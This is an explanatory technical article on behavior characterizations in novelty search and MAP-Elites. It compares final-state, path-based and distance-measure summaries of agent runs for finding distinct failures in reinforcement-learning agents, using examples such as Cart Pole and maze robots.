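# Behavior characterizations: summarizing an agent's long runs so that different failures stay distinct

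## Why a search for varied failures needs a summary of each run

A behavior characterization is a rule that turns the full record of what an agent did into a short list of numbers. It comes from evolutionary computation, the branch of computer science that improves programs and designs by copying them, altering the copies at random and keeping some of the results. Around 2008, researchers in that field began rewarding candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones instead of for getting closer to a goal, which required measuring how different two behaviors were. Software testers later used the same method to collect many distinct ways in which a finished agent fails. If the summary leaves out what distinguishes two failures, they count as one, however different they are.

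### One run of a simple task

Cart Pole is a standard practice problem in which an agent (here, a program that acts step by step in some environment) moves a cart to keep a pole hinged on it upright. Gymnasium is a widely used library of such tasks. Its introductory guide, *Basic Usage*, lists the four numbers that make up the state at each step: the cart's position, the cart's velocity, the pole's angle and how fast that angle is changing. At each step, the agent pushes the cart either left or right. According to the library's *Cart Pole* page, an episode ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, when the cart's center gets more than 2.4 units from the middle of the track, or after 500 steps. Each step earns one point.

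The policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its next action. In Cart Pole it takes the four numbers and returns "left" or "right"; in practice it is usually a neural network. A run, or trajectory, is the whole sequence of states and actions, which Raisbeck, Allen and Lee (2021) write in *Agent Spaces* as (s₀, a₀), (s₁, a₁), (s₂, a₂) and so on. Even in a toy problem like Cart Pole, a full run has 500 states of four numbers each plus 500 actions, or 2,500 numbers.

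A run's score is not enough to summarize it, because different runs can earn the same score. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) point out in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* that every successful Cart Pole test produces exactly the same reward. The score is only slightly better at separating failures. For example, a run in which the pole topples left at step 200 and a run in which the cart rolls off the right end at step 200 both earn 200 points.

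The other obvious way is to keep everything and compare two runs step by step, but this quickly runs into a problem because runs differ in length. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2025) sorted the failures of a simulated car, a parking agent and a walking robot into types, and padded the shorter runs with zeros. Whether padding distorts the comparison depends on what zero means. In Cart Pole, four zeros describe a centered cart with a motionless, upright pole, so a run that failed at step 60 would look perfectly balanced from step 61 on.

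Timing is a worse problem. Suppose the pole rocks steadily between three degrees left and three degrees right in two runs that differ only in which way it tips first. Anyone watching would call the two rocking runs the same behavior, but their angles are opposite at every moment, so a step-by-step comparison puts them twice as far from each other as either is from a run in which the pole never moves. Gymnasium also draws all four starting numbers at random between −0.05 and 0.05, so even the same policy in the same task hardly ever produces exactly the same run twice.

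### From a run to a descriptor

A behavior characterization is a function *b* that maps a run to a short vector, called the run's descriptor. For Cart Pole, one might choose the cart's final position and the pole's largest tilt. A run in which the cart drifted to the right edge and the pole tilted at most 5 degrees from vertical would then have the descriptor (2.4, 5). *Discovering and Exploiting Sparse Rewards in a Learned Behavior Space* (Paolo, Coninx and colleagues, 2021) describes the steps from a policy to its descriptor. A policy with certain settings passes through a sequence of states, sensors turn the states into observations, and a further function reduces the observations to the descriptor. When the task is fixed, one can leave out the intermediate steps and speak of a policy's descriptor.

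Meyerson and Miikkulainen (2017), in *Discovering Evolutionary Stepping Stones through Behavior Domination*, remark that nearly everyone in the field uses these definitions but few people write them down. They also define the behavior space as the set of possible descriptors, and a behavior distance as a measure of how far apart two descriptors are. Any function from candidates to vectors qualifies as a characterization, whether or not it is a good one. Designers pick numbers that they expect to be relevant to the task. In a maze, for example, Meyerson and Miikkulainen note that where a robot ends up matters more than which way it faces.

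### Measuring novelty

*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gave the first full account of novelty search, which ignores the objective and rewards candidates whose descriptors are far from those already found. Lehman and Stanley dropped the objective because it can mislead the search. If a two-legged robot is rewarded for distance, it can score well by falling as far forward as possible, but that doesn't lead to walking. Novelty search rewards falling in a new way, and after a few kinds of fall the robot has to stay up for a while to do something new.

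The novelty of a candidate *x* is the mean distance from its descriptor to the *k* nearest descriptors:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

Here μᵢ is the *i*-th nearest neighbor of *x*, and the experimenter chooses *k* by trial and error. Meyerson and Miikkulainen give an example with *k* = 2 and four candidates, whose descriptors are the single numbers 0, 10, 11 and 21. The candidate at 0 has its two nearest neighbors at distances 10 and 11, so its novelty is 10.5. The candidate at 10 has its two nearest at distances 1 and 10, so its novelty is 5.5. By symmetry, the candidate at 11 also gets 5.5 and the one at 21 gets 10.5, so selection favors the two at the ends.

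A fifth candidate at 10.5 would have a novelty of 0.5, because it sits between two existing behaviors, while one at 40 would have a novelty of 24. Novelty does not measure whether a behavior of 40 is good. A candidate's novelty also depends on the other candidates' behaviors. If the candidate at 21 moves to 22, the novelty of the one at 11 rises from 5.5 to 6, although its own behavior has not changed.

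The neighbors come from the current population and from an archive, a stored collection of earlier candidates. Without the archive, a population could move back and forth between regions and be rewarded for novelty each time. Lehman and Stanley add a candidate to the archive when its novelty exceeds a threshold, while Meyerson and Miikkulainen add each candidate with a fixed probability, which makes the archive a sample of where the search has been.

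### The grid of MAP-Elites

Novelty search ignores quality, whereas quality-diversity search keeps the best candidate found for each kind of behavior. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes the standard quality-diversity algorithm, MAP-Elites. The algorithm's archive is a grid, and the procedure goes as follows.

1. The user picks a measure of performance and the numbers that make up the descriptor, and cuts the range of each number into intervals. Every combination of intervals is a cell.
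2. The program generates some random candidates, runs each one and places it in the cell where its descriptor falls. If several land in one cell, the best performer stays.
3. The program picks a filled cell at random, copies the candidate in it and alters the copy, sometimes mixing in parts of another candidate.
4. It runs the altered copy and records the performance and the descriptor.
5. If the matching cell is empty, the newcomer takes it. If the cell is full, the newcomer takes it only by performing better, and the program discards the loser.
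6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat until the budget runs out.

If the ranges of the two Cart Pole numbers above are each divided into 50 intervals, a cell covers 0.096 units of track and 0.24 degrees of tilt. Two policies whose runs fall in the same cell compete for it, and only one stays in the archive, however much their runs differed in other ways.

The usual measure of variety is coverage, which *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) defines as the fraction of cells that hold a candidate. According to Mouret and Clune, a cell may stay empty either because no candidate with that descriptor can exist, perhaps for physical reasons, or because the search missed one that does. So a tester who finds no failure in a cell has not shown that the agent cannot fail in that way.

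The grid also grows too large to fill when descriptors are long. With *n* intervals for each of *d* numbers, it has *n* to the power *d* cells. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024) used two numbers with 50 intervals each, which gave 2,500 cells, and a budget of 5,000 tests, or two per cell. A third number with 50 intervals would make 125,000 cells. A fourth would make 6.25 million, and the same budget would allow only one test for every 1,250 cells. Coarser intervals only delay the problem. The survey *Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2020) gives the example of 50 numbers with just two intervals each, which make 1.13 × 10¹⁵ cells, and an empty grid of that size would take up 4 petabytes of memory. Splitting each of the 2,000 state values in a full Cart Pole run into "high" and "low" would give about 10⁶⁰² cells.

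Besides taking up memory, a grid with too many cells removes the pressure to improve, because nearly every candidate lands in an empty cell and survives. *Using Centroidal Voronoi Tessellations to Scale Up the Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites Algorithm* (2016) reports that, for this reason, people had until then run MAP-Elites only with descriptors of two to six numbers. It proposed dividing the space into a chosen number of regions, however long the descriptor. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites* (2025), which used descriptors of 2,560 numbers, found it hard to choose the right number of regions without knowing how much of the space the system can reach. Novelty search has no cells to fill, so it is less clear that long descriptors limit it in the same way. In Lehman and Stanley's maze, it worked with descriptors of 400 numbers.

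### Searching scenarios instead of policies

In all of this, the task stays the same and the candidates are policies. Mazouni and colleagues instead kept an already trained policy fixed and used scenarios as the candidates. A scenario is the starting conditions and environment settings under which the agent runs.

A scenario can be quite small. For the parking agent that Bartlett and colleagues tested, it consists of 24 values: the goal lane, the car's heading, its two starting coordinates and the state of 20 parking slots. For Cart Pole, it consists of the four starting values. Lin and colleagues also require that the tester change nothing after the agent's first action, so that any later failure is the agent's own doing.

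| | Novelty search as first designed | Failure search |
|---|---|---|
| What stays fixed | the task | the policy |
| What the search alters | the policy | the scenario |
| What the descriptor summarizes | the run | the run |
| What the user wants | a policy that solves the task | a varied set of failures |

The third row is why the old characterizations carry over. Each scenario, whether a starting position or a landscape, is described by how the policy behaves in it, so Mazouni and colleagues could borrow descriptors that others had designed for comparing policies. They did have to change the measure of quality, because pass or fail is too coarse to guide a search. They let each cell keep the scenario in which the agent earned the *least* reward, and afterwards picked out the scenarios in which it had failed.

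A tester looking for distinct failures has good reason to compare the runs as well as the scenarios. Two car parks with quite different cars in them can lead to the same scrape against the same corner, and two nearly identical starts can lead to different accidents. Comparing only the scenarios takes less computation because it skips the runs, and Bartlett and colleagues did this inside their search, with a model that predicts failure from the scenario alone. But they clustered the runs when they counted distinct failures.

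The policy also has to be the final one, because an agent may fail halfway through training on a configuration that it later learns to handle. *DreamTest* (2026), a recent method of this kind, targets configurations on which the trained agent still fails and reruns them to confirm the failures.

When runs involve chance, the same scenario can produce different runs and so different descriptors. Mazouni and colleagues at first fixed all randomness, so that each scenario gave one run and one descriptor. Their later article, Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues' *Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning Policy Testing*, also allows random runs. A common way to handle randomness is to average over runs. *AutoQD* (2025), which derives descriptors for policies automatically, averages over five runs and treats it as an advantage when runs of one policy get roughly the same descriptor. Averaging seems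 right for choosing among policies, but it can hide failures. If the cart leaves the track at −2.4 in half of its runs and at +2.4 in the other half, its average final position is 0, the same as for a cart that never left the middle.

### Two ways for a summary to go wrong

That last case is an example of conflation, Lehman and Stanley's word for giving different runs the same descriptor. One cart might creep to the right for 480 steps until it leaves the track, while another holds the center for 450 steps and then lunges off the same end. If the descriptor is the final position, both runs get the same one, and a grid keeps only one of the two scenarios. Yet a slight constant bias could explain the creeping, while the lunge suggests a bad reaction to some rare state, so an engineer would look for the two faults in different places.

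The opposite error is to separate runs that have no important differences, as the step-by-step comparison did with the rocking poles. This error is harder to notice because filling the archive with copies of a single failure raises coverage and makes the results look varied.

Lehman and Stanley hold that conflation harms a search when it hides behaviors that would have led to something better, and helps when the merged differences have nothing to do with the goal. A tester has to apply a stricter standard because the varied failures are what the search is meant to produce, not just steps toward it. Losing one to conflation therefore matters even if the search still makes progress.

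Making the descriptor longer does not settle the matter. With the intervals held fixed, an extra number can split a cell but can never merge two, so it reduces conflation and invites needless separation, and dropping a number does the reverse. Only a different choice of numbers can improve on both counts, and people disagree about which to choose:

- The final state is enough, because where a run ends is what matters about it.
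- The path must be kept in order, because runs with the same ending can get there in ways that matter.
- The states visited, and how often the agent visits each, describe the behavior without any need for their order.
- A person who knows the task should choose a few named features and events, such as the largest tilt or the first contact with the ground.
- A program should learn the summary from recorded runs, because nobody knows in advance which features will matter.

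## The view that the final state is enough

The debate over what a summary should keep started with Lehman and Stanley's (2008) *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*. They described each simulated robot in a maze only by its position when time ran out, ignoring the route it had taken. They reasoned that the task is to reach a certain place, so how the robot gets there doesn't matter.

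They also wanted to keep the search manageable. Their method could keep enlarging the robot's controller, so a search that rewarded novelty without a goal had no limit on the number of controllers it could try. But every robot has to finish somewhere on the same map, and all the controllers that finish at one point "collapse to the same behavior". A robot gets no reward for swerving differently down the same corridor. Once robots have finished in all the easy places, only one that can steer around walls will finish somewhere new.

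### The maze experiments

The robot has two controls, one for turning and one for driving. Six rangefinders measure the distance to the nearest obstacle in six directions, and four more sensors indicate the direction of the goal. A neural network converts these readings into movements for 400 steps. The robot has solved the maze if it finishes within five units of the goal.

Lehman and Stanley produced the networks with NEAT, an evolutionary method that starts from very small networks and adds nodes and connections over time. They ran it with three different rewards and otherwise identical settings. Conventional fitness-based search gave a robot a higher score the closer it finished to the goal. Novelty search scored the novelty of the robot's end point, with *k* set to 15. The third version assigned random scores, to check that novelty search did more than search at random. Each run could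 test up to 250,000 robots. The comparison between fitness and novelty is fair because both scores depended only on the robot's final position, and the novelty score didn't even use the goal's location.

Both original mazes have dead ends that bring the robot close to the goal. In the medium maze, a robot can get past them by weaving along a somewhat harder path. In the hard maze, it has to move much farther from the goal before it can reach it, so robots on the right path score badly on fitness. In their 2011 article, Lehman and Stanley added a version of the hard maze with two walls removed.

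| Runs that solved the maze | Medium maze | Hard maze | Hard maze, two walls removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty search | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 5 of 100 |
| Fitness-based search | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 2 of 100 |
| Random selection | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 | no runs |

In the medium maze, novelty search needed 18,274 tests on average and fitness-based search 56,334. In the hard maze, novelty search needed 35,109 when it succeeded, while fitness-based search did no better than random selection. (A later passage of the 2011 article gives fitness-based search four successes in the hard maze instead of three. Four is also the count for random selection, so this may be a slip, and the gap to 39 is enormous either way.)

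The last column shows a limit of the second argument for end points. With two walls gone, the robot can drive away over unlimited empty ground and finish somewhere new by leaving in a slightly different direction. Two robots that set off one degree apart are about 17 units apart after 1,000 units of travel, more than three times the distance that counted as reaching the goal, and neither has learned anything about walls. The behavior space was small in the first two mazes because the walls limited where the robot could finish. Fitness-based search did not help, since the difference between five and two successes in 100 runs is not statistically significant.

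### What the search can afford to merge

A descriptor that records only the end point is the same for every route to that point. Lehman and Stanley also tested descriptors that group nearby end points together. They laid a grid over the hard maze and gave all robots that finished in the same square the same descriptor, the square's center. They tried 24 grids, from two by two to about 17 million by 17 million, which is roughly the precision of the original coordinates, and ran the search 40 times with each. If a run had not solved the maze after 500,000 tests, it started over and the count of tests continued.

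Only 4 of the 960 runs had to start over, and only the two coarsest grids slowed the search noticeably. The four-by-four grid was the slowest, needing 117,107 tests on average, about three times the baseline. Even the two-by-two grid, with four possible descriptors, consistently led to a solution.

The other test used fitness itself as the descriptor, so a robot counted as new if it finished at a new distance from the goal. This version solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs, better than fitness-based search but far worse than novelty search with end points.

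The two-by-two grid did far better than distance to the goal, even though the grid has only four values and distance can take millions. The grid runs had a generous limit of 500,000 tests, but even the worst grid's average was less than half of the original limit of 250,000. So which runs a descriptor merges matters much more to the search's success than how many behaviors it can tell apart.

Lehman and Stanley explain this with stepping stones, their term for behaviors that don't solve the task but can develop into ones that do. In the hard maze, a robot that gets halfway along the true route is a stepping stone. Robots that finish in the same grid square count as the same, but whichever one survives, the search still has a starting point in that part of the maze. When a descendant reaches the next square, it counts as new and the search continues from there.

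Every point on a circle around the goal has the same distance to the goal. Suppose many robots have finished in a dead end 80 units from the goal, and then one finishes on the true route, 80 units away on the opposite side. Its descriptor is the same as theirs, so its novelty is close to zero and the search will probably discard it, even though it offers the best chance of getting further.

They therefore reject the simple rule that less conflation is always better. Conflation is a problem when it hides a stepping stone. *Go-Explore* (2019), which describes a method for exploring video games, has a later form of the same idea. The method groups the game's states into cells, which should merge similar states but not "meaningfully different" ones. This is hard to disagree with, but whoever designs the cells still has the difficult task of deciding which differences are meaningful.

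That decision can matter more than the maze results suggest. According to *Cell-Free Latent Go-Explore* (2022), a slight change in the cells changes Go-Explore's results about tenfold in the game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Cells do have a larger role in Go-Explore than end points do in novelty search, because Go-Explore also uses them to choose which place to return to and to divide the way there into subgoals. Still, one maze is not enough evidence that a coarse grid will set a search back by only a factor of three.

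### When nearby end points are not alike

The grid test treats two end points as similar if the straight line between them is short. *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search* (Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux, 2022) shows how misleading this can be, using an example in which the only reachable behaviors lie along a spiral. On the outermost turns, two points on neighboring turns are about 0.06 apart in a straight line but about 5.7 apart along the curve, which is the only route between them.

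Novelty search ran 20 times in each of four settings, without an archive. It covered the whole spiral only when it measured distance along the curve and used an encoding in which random changes moved candidates equally far in both directions. With straight-line distances, the search favored the outer part and neglected the center. A large archive made up for the wrong distance measure by eventually pushing the population back inward, but it needed room for more than 1,000 entries to do this reliably.

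Walls have the same effect in a maze. Two robots on either side of a wall finish at almost the same point, although one may be in a dead end and the other on the true route. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), which reused the end-position measure in several more mazes, notes that the straight-line distance to the goal ignores walls, so using it as fitness can mislead a search where there are dead ends. The distance between two end points also ignores walls, so a grid square that lies across a wall can merge behaviors that the search needs to keep apart. The two coarsest grids in the hard maze almost certainly had such squares, which may be part of the reason they were slower.

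Merging nearby end points does little harm as long as a robot that can reach one of them could reach the other after a small change. This is nearly always true in an open room, but often not in a building with many thin walls. A tester who wants a coarse grid in such a building would do better to fit the cells to the rooms than to the coordinates.

### Which part of the final state to keep

"Final state" could also mean more than position, and some parts of it are useless as descriptors. Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020), in *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, give the example of the direction a maze robot faces at the end. A robot can face every direction by turning on the spot, without exploring the maze. They reserve the term "outcome space" for descriptors that reflect what the robot is supposed to achieve. In one of their tasks, a jointed arm pushes a ball around a square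 arena, and the descriptor is the ball's final position, not the arm's final pose.

*Quality Diversity* (2016) calls this property alignment, the degree to which finding new behaviors also tends to improve performance. Alignment is hard to measure in advance, so the article gives two signs of it. Each behavior should go with a narrow range of fitness values, and neighboring behaviors should have similar best fitness. A maze robot's end position shows both signs, because each position is a fixed distance from the goal and nearby positions are generally at similar distances.

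Fitness trivially has both signs too when it is used as its own descriptor, yet novelty search with that descriptor failed in 29 of 40 runs. A designer can use the two signs to check whether a descriptor predicts the score, but not whether it keeps the stepping stones apart, because that depends on which behaviors can develop into which others.

End positions are still common as descriptors in tasks where the goal is to reach a place. *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a robot's final coordinates as the whole descriptor in its maze tasks, where the robot has 250 steps to reach its target. For simulated hopping and walking robots, it uses other summaries, such as the share of the run for which each foot touches the ground. Lehman and Stanley, who introduced the view that the final state is enough, also used more than the end point in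 2011 when they turned from mazes to a two-legged walker.

### Final states of failed runs

The final state is a good summary for a tester when the outcome itself is the harm. Someone deciding where to put crash barriers needs to know where cars leave the road, and can treat two routes to the same ditch as one problem. One archive entry for that ditch is then enough, and searching for more routes to it is wasted effort.

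An engineer who has to repair the driving policy needs to know how the car got into the ditch, and the final state doesn't show that. In their maze experiments, Lehman and Stanley counted a run as successful once one robot reached the goal by any route. The results are good evidence that merging routes doesn't prevent a search from finding a solution. But Lehman and Stanley didn't measure how many different routes the search found, which corresponds to the number of distinct failures a tester would collect.

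Maze robots can finish anywhere inside the walls. In other tasks, a failing run often stops when the agent breaks some limit, so the final states of failures cluster along that limit. For example, when the cart in Cart Pole leaves the track, its final position shows only which end it left from.

Open surroundings cause the opposite problem, as in the maze with two walls removed. If a drone loses control and flies off over a field, small differences in the wind could make the same fault end in hundreds of different places.

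In one experiment by Mazouni and colleagues, the final states of actual failures gave a different picture of their variety than another summary did. The experiment used Lunar Lander, in which a simulated spacecraft must land safely on a pad and a run can continue after the craft first touches the ground. They described each run by the craft's horizontal position and vertical speed at first contact. Guided by these two numbers, the search found many more kinds of failure than random testing did, but the final states of its failures were no more varied than those from random testing and tended to lie closer together. They interpret this to mean that the craft touched down in many different places and then hit the same edge of the landscape on its way to the pad. They conclude that looking at final states alone is "not enough to cover diverse faults".

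Someone who holds the final-state view could answer that these crashes are all one fault, an inability to get past that edge, and that the first-contact descriptor has split it into many. The experiment can't rule this out, because Mazouni and colleagues tested the policy as a black box and did not trace the crashes to their causes. It does show that changing the summary changes the number of distinct failures counted in the same runs.

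Near-failures are a clearer example of what the final state leaves out. A cart that swings out to 2.3 units and is back in the middle with the pole upright at step 500 has the same final state as a cart that hardly moved. A search that compares only final states cannot tell the two runs apart, although the first cart came within a tenth of a unit of leaving the track.

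## The view that the path must be kept in order

Recording the cart's position at several moments, instead of only at step 500, would distinguish the cart that swung out to 2.3 units from the one that hardly moved. There is a stronger reason to keep the path for some tasks, such as walking, which is a pattern of movement over time. If one robot strides steadily for three meters and another stands still for ten seconds and then scrambles three meters, a summary of their final positions would not show that they walk differently.

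Order can matter even when two runs pass through the same places. Two robots can circle a pillar in opposite directions, spend the same amount of time in each spot, and stop at the same point. Only the order in which they visited the spots shows which way each robot went.

### The walking experiment

Lehman and Stanley made the argument about walking in their 2011 article and changed their descriptor to suit it. Their simulated robot has two legs and no torso. Each hip bends in two directions and each knee in one. The robot's neural network gets only two inputs, which signal whether each foot is touching the ground. An attempt ends after 15 simulated seconds or when the robot falls. Fitness-based search rewarded the square of the distance covered.

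For novelty search, they recorded the robot's center of mass once per second, ignoring its height, and turned each position into two numbers:

$$x'_k = \mathrm{sign}(x_k - x_0)\,(x_k - x_0)^2, \qquad y'_k = \mathrm{sign}(y_k - y_0)\,(y_k - y_0)^2$$

Here (x₀, y₀) is the starting position and (xₖ, yₖ) is the position after *k* seconds. The sign distinguishes forward from backward movement, which squaring alone would not do. Fifteen seconds give 30 numbers, two per second. If the robot falls, all the remaining samples repeat the position where it fell. The distance between two descriptors is the sum of the squared differences between their entries.

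Suppose the steady robot above moves straight ahead at 0.2 meters per second, and the other robot covers its three meters in the last five seconds. After 5, 10 and 15 seconds, the steady robot's forward entries are 1, 4 and 9, and the other's are 0, 0 and 9. Both robots end at the same point, but 14 of their 15 forward entries differ.

Lehman and Stanley squared the offsets to match the fitness measure. As a result, moving 10 centimeters from the start changes an entry from 0 to 0.01, while moving from 3 meters to 3.1 changes it from 9 to 9.61. The distance measure squares these differences again, so the second change counts about 3,700 times as much as the first. Although the novelty score has no term for distance covered, it therefore distinguishes much more sharply among robots that travel far than among robots that fall near the start.

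Repeating the last position is better than padding with zeros, which would record a robot that fell two meters from the start as being back there. But the descriptor leaves out height, so a robot that falls gets the same descriptor as one that stops at the same place and time but stays standing. This probably matters little in a search for good walkers, but a tester would end up classifying a failure and a safe stop as the same behavior.

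Lehman and Stanley ran 50 novelty searches and 50 fitness-based searches. The gaits from novelty search covered 4.04 meters on average, compared with 2.88 meters for those from fitness-based search. The best gait from novelty search covered 13.7 meters, and the best from fitness-based search covered 6.8 meters. About 80% of the novelty searches found a gait with a repeating rhythm, while more than 40% of the fitness-based searches settled on a gait with fewer than four steps.

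These results compare novelty search with fitness-based search, so they don't isolate the effect of sampling over time. Novelty search had a different reward and information about timing that fitness-based search lacked. Lehman and Stanley argue that the comparison is fair because adding timing to the fitness score would have favored a particular style of walking. That seems right, but we still can't tell how much of the gain came from timing. That would require running novelty search on the same robot with end positions alone, and they do not report such a test.

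Lehman and Stanley justify sampling in the walking task on the grounds that, unlike in the maze, "the temporal pattern is fundamental to walking". Raisbeck and colleagues call this a strange argument, since every task of this kind unfolds in time. Their objection has some force, because the goal of the walking task is distance from the start, which depends only on where the robot finishes. By the reasoning Lehman and Stanley used for the maze, the end point should have been enough.

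The idea of stepping stones gives a better defense. Early in the search, nearly all the robots fall close to the start, so their end points hardly differ. A robot that swings its legs twice before falling half a meter away may lead to one that walks, while one that topples to the same spot probably won't. If they fall at different times, the samples separate them. On this account, timing helps the search find walkers even if nobody cares how they walk.

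One sample per second is still a coarse record of a gait. It shows how steadily the robot advanced, but not how its legs moved. A sway that repeats exactly once per second does not appear in the samples, and a limping robot and a hopping one can have the same descriptor if they advance at the same rate.

### Recording places instead of times

Samples at fixed times also exaggerate delays. If a robot waits two seconds and then copies another robot's walk exactly, it is behind at nearly every later sample. One could instead take ten samples at equal fractions of each run, which would also avoid padding short runs. But then a cart that rolls steadily off the track in 60 steps would look almost the same as one that creeps off in 480, because both are halfway to the edge at the halfway point.

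Another option is to record the places in the order the agent enters them, without the times. *Speciation in Behavioral Space for Evolutionary Robotics* (Trujillo, Olague and colleagues, 2011) divides a one-meter-square room into 16 cells and records a small robot's route as a string of cell labels. The program adds a label only when the robot enters a different cell, so waiting in a cell doesn't change the string. It starts recording after 500 control cycles because all the robots start from the same spot and their strings would otherwise begin alike. As with end points, large cells give different runs the same string, while very small cells turn a slight wobble into a new route.

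Trujillo and colleagues used the strings to divide a population into groups, so that several ways of driving around the room could develop side by side. They then classified the best robots by hand, by traits such as direction of travel and type of turn. In a room with one obstacle, grouping by route produced between 3.3 and 3.7 distinct strategies per search on average, while grouping by the structure of the neural networks produced 1.9. With four obstacles, the averages were closer, at 4.2 and 3.8. When the robot had to return to a charging area, grouping by route found slightly fewer strategies but with far less duplication. It produced 2 group winners per search, all different, while grouping by structure produced 10.4 winners with only 2.6 distinct strategies among them. None of these tests compared routes with end points, although end points would be a poor summary of a robot that drives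 laps until its time runs out.

Brindise, Hebbar and colleagues (2025), in *What are my options?*, use a similar descriptor to offer people a choice of routes. They divide a map into square cells and call a chain of neighboring cells a corridor. Each entry in the descriptor is a number from 1 to 4 that gives the direction from one cell to the next, or 0 if the run entered no more cells. Padding short runs with zeros is safer here than in the Cart Pole example, because 0 has no other meaning. Long runs are more of a problem, because a descriptor with four entries cannot record a fifth move.

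They tested the idea on a frozen lake, a ten-by-ten grid with holes in which the agent slips sideways on one step in ten. Their method trains a separate policy for each corridor. For two chosen corridors, its policies reached the far end safely in 48.6% and 72.6% of 500 trials. They also gave the corridor descriptor to two versions of a quality-diversity algorithm, whose best results were 1% and 38.2%.

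Brindise and colleagues attribute the difficulty to chance. Quality-diversity search depends on each policy producing one path, but on slippery ice a policy can follow a corridor once by luck and hardly ever again. Averaging several runs, the usual remedy, makes no sense for this descriptor, because the average of directions 1 and 3 is direction 2. The comparison was brief, so it is better evidence about this descriptor in a slippery world than about paths in general.

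Even when timing is ignored, one extra cell near the start of a path shifts every later entry by one place, so an entry-by-entry comparison shows differences almost everywhere.

### Lining up two runs before comparing them

Edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another, allows for such shifts. Jackson and Daley (2019), in *Novelty Search for Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy Network Weights*, applied it to the sequence of buttons that an agent presses in an Atari video game. Their example is the strings *x12345* and *12345x*. Compared step by step, the strings differ in all six positions, but their edit distance is only two, because deleting the *x* at the front and adding one at the end turns the first into the second. If each swing were one letter, the two rocking poles described at the start, which always lean in opposite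 directions, would also be two edits apart.

Edit distance doesn't need strings of equal length, but every extra letter costs at least one edit. Trujillo and colleagues therefore adjust for length. If each edit costs one, their formula for strings *A* and *B* with edit distance *E* is

$$\frac{2E}{|A| + |B| + E}$$

Two edits then give a distance of about 0.29 between strings of six letters, but only 0.03 between strings of 60. They also tried a measure based on the longest series of labels that appears in both strings in the same order, possibly with gaps. The distance is one minus the fraction of the first string's length that this series makes up. If a robot crashes after ten cells of a route that another robot completes in 100, the distance from the crashed run to the completed one is 0, but the distance from the completed run to the crashed one is 0.9, so a tester who used this measure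 would need to check both directions. In the room with one obstacle, they found no significant difference in the number of distinct strategies between their three string measures.

Jackson and Daley pad all their strings to the same length with a special symbol for the frames after the agent dies. An agent that survives 1,000 frames longer than any earlier one is then at least 1,000 edits away from all of them, whatever it does in those frames. This may partly explain why their novelty search produced longer-lived agents in some of its four games. Overall, the search found lower-scoring policies than the same algorithm did when rewarded for points. When they used edit distance only to restart a stalled search, the results beat the points-only version in two of the four games.

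The time needed to compare two strings grows with the square of their length, so Jackson and Daley cut each string into segments of 500 steps, compared corresponding segments and added up the distances. This weakens the protection against shifts, because a delay of one step adds about two edits in every segment. In a game of 10,000 steps, the delay can add 40 edits instead of 2.

Edit distance also works poorly when little else happens around the shifted event. Suppose a pole's tilt over eight steps is 0 0 3 0 0 0 0 0 in one run. In a second run, the same wobble comes three steps later, and a third run has no wobble.

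| Distance from the first run | Same wobble, three steps later | No wobble |
|---|---|---|
| Step by step, in degrees | 6 | 3 |
| Edit distance | 2 | 1 |
| Dynamic time warping, in degrees | 0 | 3 |

Both of the first two measures put the run without a wobble closer to the original than the run with a late one. Only dynamic time warping, a technique long used in speech recognition, gives the order most people would expect. It keeps the steps of both runs in order but lets one step match several steps of the other run, and it looks for the matching with the lowest total difference. If *D*(*i*, *j*) is the lowest cost of matching the first *i* steps of run *a* with the first *j* steps of run *b*, then

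$$D(i,j) = d(a_i, b_j) + \min\{D(i-1,j),\ D(i,j-1),\ D(i-1,j-1)\}$$

where *d* is the difference between two single states. Since a step can match several others, runs of different lengths need no padding. The method also works directly on angles and positions, whereas edit distance needs them sorted into a limited set of symbols.

But the same freedom means that the distance doesn't reflect how long a behavior lasts. A pole that leans three degrees for one step and one that leans three degrees for 200 steps can be at distance 0, as long as both are upright before and after. Anyone who considers a long lean worse than a short one has to limit how far the matching can stretch, and so decide how much delay is harmless.

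Gomez (2009), in *Sustaining diversity using behavioral information distance*, proposed a measure that needs no matching of steps. The idea is that if two runs have a lot in common, a file-compression program can store them together in little more space than one of them takes alone. As Raisbeck and colleagues give the formula, with *C* for compressed length and *ab* for the two records joined end to end, the distance is

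$$\mathrm{NCD}(a,b) = \frac{C(ab) - \min\{C(a), C(b)\}}{\max\{C(a), C(b)\}}$$

Suppose the two records compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately. If they compress to 520 bytes together, the distance is (520 − 400)/500, or 0.24. If they compress to 900 bytes together, they share nothing the compressor can use, and the distance is 1.

Gomez's measure again needs no padding for runs of different lengths, and a delay adds little to the distance because a compressor can reuse a repeated passage wherever it occurs. For the same reason, the measure is poor at detecting large changes of order. If one run has a long stretch of steady driving followed by a long stretch of swerving, and another has the same stretches in the opposite order, a compressor can reuse both almost whole, whereas edit distance would put the runs far apart. Lehman and Stanley mention the measure as a possible help in tasks where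 it is hard to say what counts as behavior, and that may be its best use. Someone with a particular reason to keep the path in order would probably do better with a measure suited to that reason.

### Whole paths in recent work on robots

In *Trajectory First*, Braun, Auddy and Toussaint (2025) use ordered paths to help robots find different ways of doing one task. They argue that training a policy through small changes rarely finds a substantially different way to do the task. For example, when they used an existing method to train five policies to press a button, all five often used the same part of the robot.

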